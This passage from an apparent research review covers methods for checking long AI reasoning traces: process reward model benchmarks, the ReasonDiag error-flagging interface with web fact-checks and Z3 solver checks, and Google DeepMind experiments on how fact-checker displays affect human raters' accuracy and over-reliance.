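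Sun and colleagues ran 13 process reward models on ProcessBench and on LSR-Ben, their own collection of 3,595 traces in science and logic. They also prompted general language models to find the first error. Two of these language models appear below with and without extended thinking before the verdict.

| Checker | ProcessBench | Science and logic (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
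| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, trained on more than maths | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with extended thinking | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with extended thinking | 84.4 | 64.4 |

The first two models are process reward models trained on maths, and both lose more than half their score on other subjects. The general models lose less, so a user who wants a second opinion on a biology question would probably do better with one of them. Part of the difficulty is that people find these judgments hard too. Three trained annotators examined each science and logic trace, and even after seeing each other's arguments, all three agreed on only 76% of the traces the researchers kept.

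The two kinds of checker also fail differently. In science and logic traces that contained an error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed the first wrong step 57% of the time, flagged an earlier, correct step 17% of the time, and identified the right step 27% of the time. GPT-5.5 missed the first wrong step in 18% of the traces but flagged an earlier, correct step in 42%. The four best process reward models were weakest on errors involving outside knowledge, missing 67% of them on average. Such errors can be hard to spot from the trace alone because the false fact may be consistent with the rest of it.

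ProcessBench is an imperfect guide to what a reader would see. Its solutions average about seven steps, so it doesn't test traces that run for pages. It gives no credit for flagging the second wrong step instead of the first, although that flag might still prompt a reader to recheck the reasoning. It also ignores everything after the first error, so it doesn't measure how many flags a whole trace would get.

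### High scores for plausible wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues looked at every step instead of just the first error. They used PRMBench, a set of maths solutions in which a language model inserted particular types of error and people then checked the results. They found that process reward models often give high scores to steps that read well but are wrong. The table converts their results into false flags and missed errors. They call a missed error a "false positive" because they use "positive" to mean a correct step.

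| Checker | Correct steps flagged | Wrong steps passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 4.6% | 69.3% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 4.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 41.8% |
| ThinkPRM-7B, which writes a rationale | 16.7% | 49.1% |
| GenPRM-7B, which writes a rationale and runs code | 47.8% | 26.1% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, but here it accepts more than two-thirds of the wrong steps. The inserted errors may be subtler or less natural than those models make themselves, so the rate could differ in ordinary traces.

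Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are, because a solution usually contains several correct steps before it goes wrong. A model that leans towards labelling steps "correct" is therefore right most of the time during training.

The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the model on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, and rewards it for scoring the right one higher. PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also raised the share of correct steps flagged as wrong to 12.7%. Scores on ProcessBench changed little and did not always improve, rising from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems and falling from 66.7 to 64.8 on one of the olympiad sets.

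The paper argues that missed errors matter more than false flags. Suppose a program samples many solutions and picks one that the checker passes, and the checker never flags a correct solution. If p is the share of sampled solutions that are correct and α is the share of wrong ones that pass, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p at 0.5 and α at 0.4, that is 71%, no matter how many solutions the program samples. False flags only make the program sample more.

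That argument doesn't carry over well to a person with one trace to read, because a program can discard a good solution and sample another, but a person has to reread every flagged step. If the PRMBench rates held in the 100-step trace with 2 errors, the original Qwen model would average 0.6 true flags and 4.5 false ones. After PRISM, it would average 1.1 true flags and 12.4 false ones, so precision would fall from about 12% to 8%. The retrained model would catch more errors, but a reader would have to check roughly 13 flags to benefit.

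Readers could also take a low PRISM score to mean that a step is false when it only comes too early. To make the training pairs harder, the researchers used later steps from the same solution as wrong answers to the question of what comes next. In a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be true but still a bad next line if the simplification hasn't happened yet.

### Rationales and code before the score

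Some newer process reward models write out their reasoning before they score a step. GenPRM, which Zhao and colleagues built, first analyses the step in words and then writes a short Python program to check it. After reading the program's output, it answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", which the researchers can average over eight runs.

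A 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench in a single run and 80.5 with eight runs. A model of the same size, trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" without writing anything first, scored 60.0. With code switched off, leaving only the written analysis, the eight-run system scored 79.3, so writing and running code added about one point. Separate versions trained on only one kind of check scored 78.8 with analysis and 69.6 with code. The program tests only what the model writes it to test, so it can miss the discount error, as the calculator did.

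Most of the benefit thus seems to come from reasoning before the verdict, and Sun and colleagues' results also suggest this. Extended thinking raised the ProcessBench score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, from 54.1 to 73.6. It raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by only one point, but that model was already the best in their comparison.

A model that gives a rationale can still flag many correct steps. Of the five models Agrawal and colleagues compared on PRMBench, GenPRM caught the largest share of wrong steps, but it also flagged nearly half of the correct ones. At that rate, it would raise about 47 false flags in the 100-step trace. But it does well on ProcessBench, so its precision in a real interface would depend heavily on the traces and the cutoff.

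GenPRM's analyses would at least give a reader a stated reason to check, as a critic's comment does. Zhao and colleagues showed that the analyses help other language models revise their solutions, with accuracy rising over several rounds. People could find them harder to use, especially if a fluent but wrong analysis makes a correct step look doubtful.

### Studies with users

A search of research preprints found no controlled study that shows process reward model scores to end users and measures whether their judgments improve, though one may exist outside the sources searched. Benchmark accuracy is not a substitute for such a study, because it doesn't measure which steps people would reread or whether they would overrule a wrong score.

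The most closely related experiments didn't show participants scores for reasoning steps. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave paid online participants eight problems with one of five kinds of display, including full traces and summaries. The error-detection experiments by Park and colleagues and Lim and colleagues didn't show step scores either. Other researchers have tested colour-coded scores for factual claims, but a claim can be true even if the step that uses it is invalid.

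Lim and colleagues' task would suit such a study. Participants chose the step with the error, or answered "No error" or "I cannot determine", and then described the type of error and its effect on the answer. Researchers could show the same traces with and without scores and compare how often people find the error. Some traces would need a plausible wrong step with a high score, to test whether the score makes people miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

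## ReasonDiag: fact-checking and logic checks on each step

*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, an interface that marks suspected errors in a long reasoning trace and shows the reader the reasons for each mark. It is designed to replace the plain text of a trace in a chat window, for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. Before building the interface, its developers surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, some of whom already checked doubtful steps by searching the web. ReasonDiag automates that search and adds a logic solver to check inferences that a web search can't verify.

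### From sentences to checks

The developers illustrate the system with the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace dates the launch to 1992 instead of 1990, so the subtraction, 2025 − 1992, is valid but gives 33 years instead of 35.

ReasonDiag processes a trace in five stages:

1. It splits the text into sentences and treats each one as a step.
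2. GPT-5 labels the role of each step, such as planning or computing, and selects the steps that make a checkable claim. A remark like "This seems reasonable" drops out here.
3. For each checkable step, GPT-5 lists the earlier steps it relies on, which are its premises. The question itself can also be a premise.
4. Loki, an open-source fact-checking tool, turns the step into short queries, searches the web, and labels what it finds as supporting, refuting or irrelevant.
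5. GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into logical formulas, and then into a Python program for a solver called Z3.

In the Hubble example, the search should find the correct launch year. The solver should accept the subtraction because it takes 1992 as given, so a solver alone would pass the whole trace.

The interface draws steps as circles, with red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. A green circle with a red outline marks a step that looks correct in itself but relies on an error, as the subtraction does.

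### How a solver tests an inference

Z3 takes a list of constraints and looks for values that meet all of them. The constraints are satisfiable if such values exist and unsatisfiable otherwise.

One can test whether a conclusion follows from some premises by adding the conclusion's negation to them. If the combined list is unsatisfiable, the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false, so the conclusion follows. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics prove this equivalence, and Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page in its Z3 guide, uses the same method to prove that a formula is always true.

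Suppose the premises are that the launch was in 1992 and that the interval is 2025 minus the launch year. The table gives the solver's results for three possible conclusions.

| Conclusion | Premises plus conclusion | Premises plus its opposite | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The interval is 33 years | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | It follows |
| The interval is 35 years | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | It contradicts the premises |
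| The telescope has been in use for 33 years | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | It doesn't follow, but nothing contradicts it |

The last conclusion needs a further premise, that the telescope has been in use ever since its launch.

According to *When the Chain Breaks*, any small leap or unstated assumption makes Z3 return "unsatisfiable". That doesn't match the standard test, since the last row of the table contains such a leap and both of its results are satisfiable. An "unsatisfiable" result means that the step contradicts its premises if the program added the conclusion itself, or that the step is valid if the program added the conclusion's negation.

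The developers probably use "unsatisfiable" loosely to mean a failed check, since they want to catch leaps as well as contradictions. Their published prompts don't confirm this, because they have GPT-5 write only the premises and the conclusion, not the code that queries the solver. If the program does add the conclusion itself and flag "unsatisfiable" results, it catches contradictions but misses every leap.

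*Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to support their answers with solver code, also requires the premises to be satisfiable by themselves. Contradictory premises are unsatisfiable whatever is added to them, so without this condition every conclusion would pass. This matters when a trace corrects an earlier step. If it gives the launch date as 1992 and later as 1990, a solver given both dates as premises would accept an interval of 33, 35 or 500 years.

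The result also depends on how GPT-5 translates the text into formulas. In the earlier discount example, the trace took 15% off both items instead of only the first. A correct translation of the question would set the total at 150 × 0.85 + 90, and the solver would find that 204 contradicts it. But if GPT-5 overlooked the word "only", the solver would confirm the wrong total. GPT-5 reads the preceding reasoning while it translates, so it could repeat the trace's misreading.

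### Where false flags come from

The fact check flags a step when sources refute it, when sources conflict, or when the search finds no sources. The developers chose this rule to miss as few errors as possible, so a true but obscure claim can be marked red just because no web page covers it.

A search can also return the wrong evidence. One mathematical trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is 15, which is the sixth triangular number, 21, minus the third, 6. But the fact-checker found a related claim that wasn't equivalent and treated it as a refutation. ReasonDiag then flagged a run of 18 steps that traced back to that statement.

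Logic checks wrongly flag some steps because people and models both leave out obvious premises. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents another Z3 checker that distinguishes the three outcomes in the table above. When a step doesn't follow, a language model looks for the missing premise in the source text or in common sense. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the trace concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't prove this until the model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

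Feng and colleagues also ran a version that didn't supply missing premises. A trace passed only if every step did.

| Subject | Correct answers | Traces that passed, premises supplied | Traces that passed, premises not supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 3.3% |
| Biomedical questions | 81.4% | 25.3% | 2.9% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 0.6% |

Some of the failed traces must have contained real mistakes, since a bad argument can still reach the right answer, but it is hard to believe that more than 96% of them did. A reader shown the strict version's flags would mostly see ordinary gaps in writing.

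Supplying premises creates the opposite risk, because an invented premise can make a bad step pass the check. Feng and colleagues had a second language model judge the common-sense premises, and it accepted 84% to 93% of them, depending on the subject. They acknowledge that their checker verifies only the translated formulas, so it can't guarantee that the original sentences are correct.

ReasonDiag takes its premises from the question and the earlier steps. Its method for finding them had 90% recall in earlier work, so the solver may sometimes lack a premise that the trace states.

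### What a flag shows the reader

Clicking on a flagged step opens a window that gives the type of error and the reasons for the flag. For a factual error, it shows the supporting and refuting evidence with some explanation. For a logical error, it lists all the premises the step relies on.

The factual window gives the reader evidence to compare with the claim, such as a source that gives 1990, which would settle the Hubble date. The logical window requires more work, because the reader has to judge whether anything is missing between the premises and the conclusion. Readers see the red mark before they open either window, whereas Google DeepMind researchers have tested displays that show evidence without a verdict.

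### Accuracy on 13 traces

The developers tested the pipeline on 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with known errors. The traces contained 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 were checkable. Ten annotators, nine of them PhD students or graduates and one an author of the paper, shared the labelling of the checkable sentences. They also marked errors that the trace later corrected.

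The main comparison was with a simpler checker, in which GPT-5 answered yes or no when asked whether each sentence contained an error. A second prompt, adapted from one for judging whole sections, detected almost no errors.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, yes-or-no prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, adapted section prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

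F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For ReasonDiag, the harmonic mean of the averages 0.306 and 0.801 is 0.443, and for the yes-or-no prompt it is 0.522. The reported F1 values are lower because the developers calculated precision, recall and F1 for each trace and then averaged each measure over the 13 traces. Recalculating F1 from the published figures for each trace gives the reported 0.386, within rounding.

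This method gives a trace with 28 checkable sentences the same weight as one with 154, which makes ReasonDiag look more precise than it was on long traces, the ones it is supposed to make manageable. On the five traces with more than 100 checkable sentences, its precision averaged about 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the yes-or-no prompt. On the other eight, the averages were 0.43 and 0.50.

On two of the long traces, ReasonDiag found every error, but its precision was only 0.08 and 0.05. The published rates are rounded, but they imply roughly that one trace had 10 errors among 150 checkable sentences, the other had 7 among 154, and ReasonDiag flagged about 130 sentences in each. Flagging every checkable sentence would have given the same recall, with a precision of 0.07 and 0.05, so on these traces the flags gave readers almost no help in locating the errors.

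The developers trace most of this to early steps that the system wrongly flagged, including the one about triangular numbers. The flags then spread to later steps that depended on them, in one case through 98 steps in a row. Across all 13 traces, 44.48% of the false flags had spread from an earlier step.

ReasonDiag's recall was higher than the yes-or-no prompt's on seven traces, the same on three and lower on three. Some of that advantage may come from flagging more sentences. A prompt that told GPT-5 to flag anything doubtful would probably also have found more errors, as the most sensitive prompt did in the study by Park and colleagues. The test doesn't compare the two checkers at the same number of flags, so it can't show whether the search and the solver find errors more efficiently than GPT-5 alone.

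The accuracy of such systems also varies with the model they use. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, *ReasoningLens* (2026), a later system for diagnosing traces, had F1 scores (out of 100) as low as 39.0 for knowledge errors and 34.6 for logical errors. It did notably better with stronger models. ReasonDiag lets its operators replace GPT-5 with another model, but its published accuracy applies only to GPT-5.

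### The case for favouring recall

The developers argue that recall matters more than precision here, because a missed error can mislead readers or make them search the whole trace. A false flag mainly gives them one more item to check on a much shorter list.

This works when the list is short, but in the two traces with about 130 flags each, the list was nearly as long as the trace. The argument also holds only if readers check the flags and recognise the false ones. If they believe a false flag, they may reject a correct answer, which is worse than losing a few minutes. And if most of the flags they check are false, they may stop checking, as Trębacz and colleagues warned about developers and code reviews.

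The developers also cite earlier evidence that users prefer recall. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. They compared two versions that were each right half the time, one designed to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid missing requests. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people were more willing to accept the version that raised more false alarms.

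Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this was because false alarms were easier to recover from. A user can tell at once that a highlighted "Yesterday's meeting was good" isn't a request, but has to enter the date and time by hand when the assistant misses a real one. By contrast, dismissing the flag on the triangular numbers takes some algebra. The email study also measured how people felt about the assistant, not whether they caught more errors with it.

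A better argument for ReasonDiag is that many of its false flags spread from an earlier one. A reader who traces a long red stretch back to one step and sees that this step is correct can disregard the flags that spread from it. But the reader must know enough to reject the first flag, and more than half of the false flags did not spread this way.

The developers suggest that future versions check whether the pipeline and a prompted model agree, to reduce false flags without losing recall. Requiring both to agree before flagging a step would probably improve precision, but recall could only stay the same or fall. In one trace, ReasonDiag found all the errors and the yes-or-no prompt found a third, so requiring agreement would have missed at least two-thirds of them.

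### Interviews with 16 users

The developers then interviewed 16 people from a local university, aged 18 to 31, most of whom used reasoning models nearly every day. Each session lasted about 50 minutes. After a guided tour and some time to explore, participants examined two traces, judged whether the reasoning was correct, located the errors and explained them.

One 97-step trace worked through a puzzle printed on the demonstration page for *When the Chain Breaks*, which asks for the sum of the missing digits in 6K0L − M9N4 = 2011. The solution is 6005 − 3994, so the sum is 17. One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, clicked on the final answer and followed the red path back to the step where the error began. The trace called for borrowing from the thousands but didn't reduce the thousands digit, which would make M equal to 4 instead of 3.

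In the other trace, the model answered a question about the 1977 baseball season. A machine-learning student noticed that the model first recalled a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as a fact, without finding new evidence.

Participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, 6.06 for diagnosing them and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. They gave their lowest rating, 5.44, to how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One participant said it was impossible to tell which steps the lines connected once many of them crossed.

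Participants could diagnose plain factual errors immediately when they had the evidence in front of them. Subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. One participant said that finding the cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Some wanted the system to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence. The solver could already make this distinction for logical errors if the program ran both tests in the table above, once with the conclusion and once with its opposite.

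These ratings measure what people thought of the tool. The paper doesn't report how many participants found the errors or explained them correctly, and no control group did the same tasks with plain text. Its claim that ReasonDiag helps people more than reading plain text is therefore based on participants' impressions and two case studies. A control group could do better than expected, since Lim and colleagues' participants found most planted errors in plain traces without any flags, but those traces were much shorter than the ones used here.

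The interviews also don't show how people respond to false flags. The paper doesn't report how often participants opened the evidence before accepting a red mark, or whether they ever overruled one. The trace about triangular numbers would be a good test, because a reader who believes the first false flag has a reason to reject the correct steps that depend on the flagged step.

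## Google DeepMind's comparison of fact-checker displays

ReasonDiag marks a step in red and shows the evidence only when the reader clicks on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people see the evidence without a verdict. The researchers, then at Google DeepMind, showed different groups different parts of one fact-checker's output, so the quality of the checking stayed the same across groups. The participants were paid raters who judged single sentences from chatbot answers, not steps in a reasoning trace.

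In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk from an earlier stage of the project, Bridgers (2024) described the aim as a display that helps people when the checker is right without doing harm when it is wrong.

### The sentences and the fact-checker

The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users' questions in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae.

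Participants could rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the researchers treated the last three as "inaccurate". Participants could also answer "can't confidently assess", which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

The checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five stages:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
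2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence says about each claim and gives a verdict on it.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

In the paper's example, the checker examines whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It quotes from one page that adults need 40 mg a day and from another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. It then explains that this is a significant share of the daily amount and concludes that the sentence is accurate.

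To measure the checker's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 runs per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the checker's verdict and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence score. If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the score is 0.61. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the score can't fall below 0.5. The scores matched the checker's actual accuracy fairly well.

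People saw only one of these runs, the one that a separate reward model rated highest among those that reached the majority verdict. In the invented example, a reader would see an argument for "accurate" and, unless the display included the confidence score, couldn't tell that 13 other runs had reached the opposite conclusion.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences. In a first wave without assistance, individual raters were right on 75.1%, and majority votes of several raters were right on 84.7%. Asking people to recheck every sentence would therefore have lowered accuracy.

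The checker did much worse where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with about 71% for the raters' majority votes. The researchers sent these sentences to people and kept the checker's verdict on the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, and they acknowledge that it might work less well on new ones.

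The rule concentrates people's effort where the checker's errors are most common, but it misses just over half of them. By these figures, the checker made about 236 errors, about 111 of them on the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences that nobody reviewed.

### Nine ways to show one fact-check

For the main comparison, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and divided them into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the other nine each saw a different display. The groups averaged about 72 people, and each person rated about 36 sentences, taking roughly four minutes per sentence. All participants could search the web themselves.

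The displays drew on five parts of the checker's output:

- **Search results:** the queries, with the pages they found and a snippet from each
- **Evidence:** the selected quotations with links, always together with the search results
- **Reasoning:** the list of claims and an explanation of what the evidence says about each
- **Verdicts:** the conclusion on the sentence and, where the reasoning was visible, on each claim
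- **Confidence:** the score in words and as a percentage, such as "low (65%)"

One group saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and evidence. Six displays combined the reasoning, verdicts and confidence in different ways. The last group saw two complete fact-checks without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers describe this as a simple form of debate.

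The fact-check appeared above the sentence, so participants usually saw the checker's output before they formed a view. It had a title describing it as experimental and, below that, a warning that it could be misleading. The tutorial had already told participants that the checker made mistakes and to use its information only as far as they judged it valid.

### Accuracy with each display

The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. The ranges and the values marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's averages and regression coefficients.

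| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (unaided) | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 64% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdicts | 69–71% | 78% or more | 53–57% |
| Overall verdict only | 69–71% | 78% or more | 53–57% |
| Overall verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
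| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

The paper gives two different figures for the unaided group. The caption of a chart puts its accuracy at 69.3%, while the appendix puts it at 67.3%. Only the lower figure fits the split by whether the checker was right:

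0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4

The checker would have had to be right on about 80% of the sentences to average 69.3%, so the gain from evidence is about six points, not the four that the caption implies.

Evidence with search results was the only display that raised average accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A difference that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time if the display had no effect (p = .023). However, the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group and didn't adjust this figure for multiple comparisons. A strict correction would require a p-value below about .006. Evidence also did significantly better than the verdict with confidence and the two opposing fact-checks, but its lead over the other displays could be due to chance.

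### Agreement with right and wrong verdicts

The full fact-check with verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points where the checker was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy was only slightly higher than with no help.

There were only two possible answers, so a person who was wrong when the checker was wrong had almost always given the same answer as the checker. Unaided raters therefore matched its verdict on about 71% of the sentences it got right and 39% of those it got wrong. With the full fact-check, these figures rose to 86% and 55%. Agreement rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, so the display made people more willing to accept verdicts without making them noticeably better at telling good verdicts from bad ones.

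With evidence, by contrast, agreement rose by 8 points where the checker was right and fell slightly where it was wrong. This is closer to what a useful check should do, but the second result is less certain. The 8-point gain was statistically significant (p = .009). The absence of harm where the checker was wrong rests on about 111 sentences, and the paper's standard errors suggest that the data are also compatible with a loss of about five points.

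The harm from the full fact-check is better established than the benefit of evidence, since the harm would remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, the regression adjusts for differences between raters but not between sentences, so all these effects could vary more on a new set of sentences than the p-values imply.

Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when it is shown with reasoning or a confidence score. The results support this clearly for reasoning, but only weakly for confidence. When the checker was wrong, showing the verdict with confidence lowered accuracy significantly (p = .042). The effect of showing the verdict alone just missed the usual threshold for significance, but the estimated losses for the two displays are close.

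Showing the reasoning without the verdicts may not have protected people either. The estimated loss for this display is between 4 and 8 points, although it was not statistically significant. An explanation can reveal the verdict even when the display omits it. The one about strawberries begins with the statement that multiple sources confirm they contain vitamin C, and most readers could infer the verdict from that.

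Adding a confidence score to the checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts left people's accuracy almost unchanged, whether the checker was right or wrong. This was so even though every sentence in this comparison had a score of 62% or less, which gave people who saw it a reason to doubt every verdict.

The two opposing fact-checks did not measurably help or harm participants. Participants had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest display, and the researchers suspect that some ignored it. The checker had no training in arguing for both sides, so a better version might have more effect.

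Search results alone also had no clear effect. The evidence display may have been useful because it showed selected quotations, whereas people given a list of search results had to find the relevant lines themselves. But the difference between search results (68.7%) and the evidence display (73.3%) was not statistically significant. Every display made people slower than they were without help, and the group that saw search results took the longest per sentence.

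Participants answered only once, so the results can't show how many gave up a correct judgment. Similarly, the measure of under-reliance can't separate out people who rejected a correct verdict, because it includes every wrong answer on sentences the checker got right, even from people who never saw the verdict.

### Wrong verdicts based on sound evidence

"Checker wrong" means only that the checker's overall verdict was wrong, and a wrong verdict can still be based on accurate quotations. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their measure of over-reliance.

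Suppose a sentence says a museum is free to visit, and the checker finds the museum's official page, which says "Free entry for under-18s". If the checker concludes that the sentence is accurate, its verdict is wrong, but the quotation it found shows the error. People who see only the quotation can notice the age limit, while those who also see the verdict and an explanation that the official page confirms free entry have less reason to read the quotation closely.

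In such cases, the evidence display protects people by leaving out the part of the output that is wrong, but this doesn't mean that people can recognise bad evidence. If the museum checker had instead found an old page from before the museum began charging, a reader who saw only that quotation would probably have been misled even without a verdict.

Showing quotations that match their source word for word prevents the checker from inventing them, but the checker still selects which ones to show. To find out how people respond to bad evidence, the researchers would have to judge the quotations separately from the verdict and compare cases where only the quotations or only the verdict was wrong. The published breakdown combines these cases.

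### Bonuses and practice

To test whether raters had relied on the checker just to get through the work, Jain and colleagues reran three of the conditions with new participants and promised to double their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. On the sentences where the checker was wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% with the bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. Raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored an estimated 40% on those sentences, so the bonus did not stop them from following wrong verdicts.

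The bonus also narrowed the advantage of evidence. Raters who saw the evidence scored 72.4% overall, compared with 68.9% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

Practice had a larger effect. In a later wave, the researchers opened the study to the whole pool of participants, many of whom had experience with this task or similar ones. Each of the four groups had an average of 471 people. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the evidence group in the main comparison. Showing evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The full display, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004), while the version without confidence made no significant difference.

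A likely explanation is that experienced raters had learned to find for themselves what the checker used to find for them, so its quotations added little, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers did not train a random half of the raters and compare them with the rest. Less able raters may have dropped out of the pool. People could also join more than one group in the later wave, so some "unaided" raters may have picked up search habits from the checker's displays.

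Practice may also have raised the paper's best result for people and the checker combined. The whole system was right on 91.3% of the test set when majority votes of raters with evidence decided the 280 uncertain sentences, and on 89.3% when unaided raters decided them. But the ratings made with evidence came from a group open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided ratings came from the first wave. In the later wave, when both groups came from the experienced pool, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%. Most of the two-point advantage may therefore have come from practice, which the researchers mention as a possible factor.

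### Routing by confidence on other tasks

Sending uncertain cases to people improved accuracy even in the later wave, when the displays no longer helped. Two follow-up projects, also led by Jain, suggest that this improvement depended heavily on the task. Participants in both projects answered questions or judged AI behaviour, and neither project tested showing people evidence without a suggested answer.

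Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on subjects such as science, factual questions and the detection of deception. On the test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending its uncertain answers to people raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, which left few answers for people to correct. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

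People had more to contribute in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). On eight sets of safety-related tasks, Claude Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items. Always choosing correctly between its answer and the majority vote of unaided people would have raised this to 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for routing items to people or the model in each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

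Google DeepMind's fact-checker had an advantage here because its confidence scores were well calibrated. A system without well-calibrated scores can send people cases it would have got right and keep ones it gets wrong.

The follow-ups found the same uneven effect when people saw a model's suggestions. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong. Shi and colleagues showed three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, to discourage people from just choosing its top answer. On questions the model got wrong, majority votes were right 20.6% of the time among people who saw the candidates and 36.7% among people who worked unaided. According to the paper, the groups were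 not randomly assigned in a way that would show the candidates caused this difference, so it is weaker evidence than the DeepMind comparison.

Shi and colleagues recommend evidence-focused help as a promising starting point. They base this on the DeepMind result, so their recommendation is not independent support for it.

Telling people that an AI system has deferred a case to them can change their judgment. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people's accuracy on wildlife conservation data depended on whether they were told the system's prediction and its decision to defer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians made significantly more false-negative errors when they knew that the AI had abstained. A product that labels a step "uncertain, please check" may therefore change how people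 judge that step.

### Applying the results to ordinary users

The DeepMind raters were paid, had completed a tutorial and had passed a short quiz. A user who wants a quick answer may never open a list of quotations, and the benefit of evidence depends on people reading it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), however, people treated the evidence behind the AI's output as their most important consideration, whether or not they also saw an explanation. They also engaged with sources much more when the evidence was placed next to the output than when sources were linked, which is the usual practice.

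Users would also see a different mix of cases from the main comparison, which covered only sentences on which the checker was unsure and often wrong. Following its verdicts does more harm than usual on those sentences. Over the full range of sentences, Jain and colleagues found that people with assistance did better than people without it, but worse than the checker alone, which was right 87.7% of the time. A user who copied every verdict would therefore have been right more often than one who studied the evidence and decided independently. The displays with verdicts also did relatively better on sentences where the checker was more confident.

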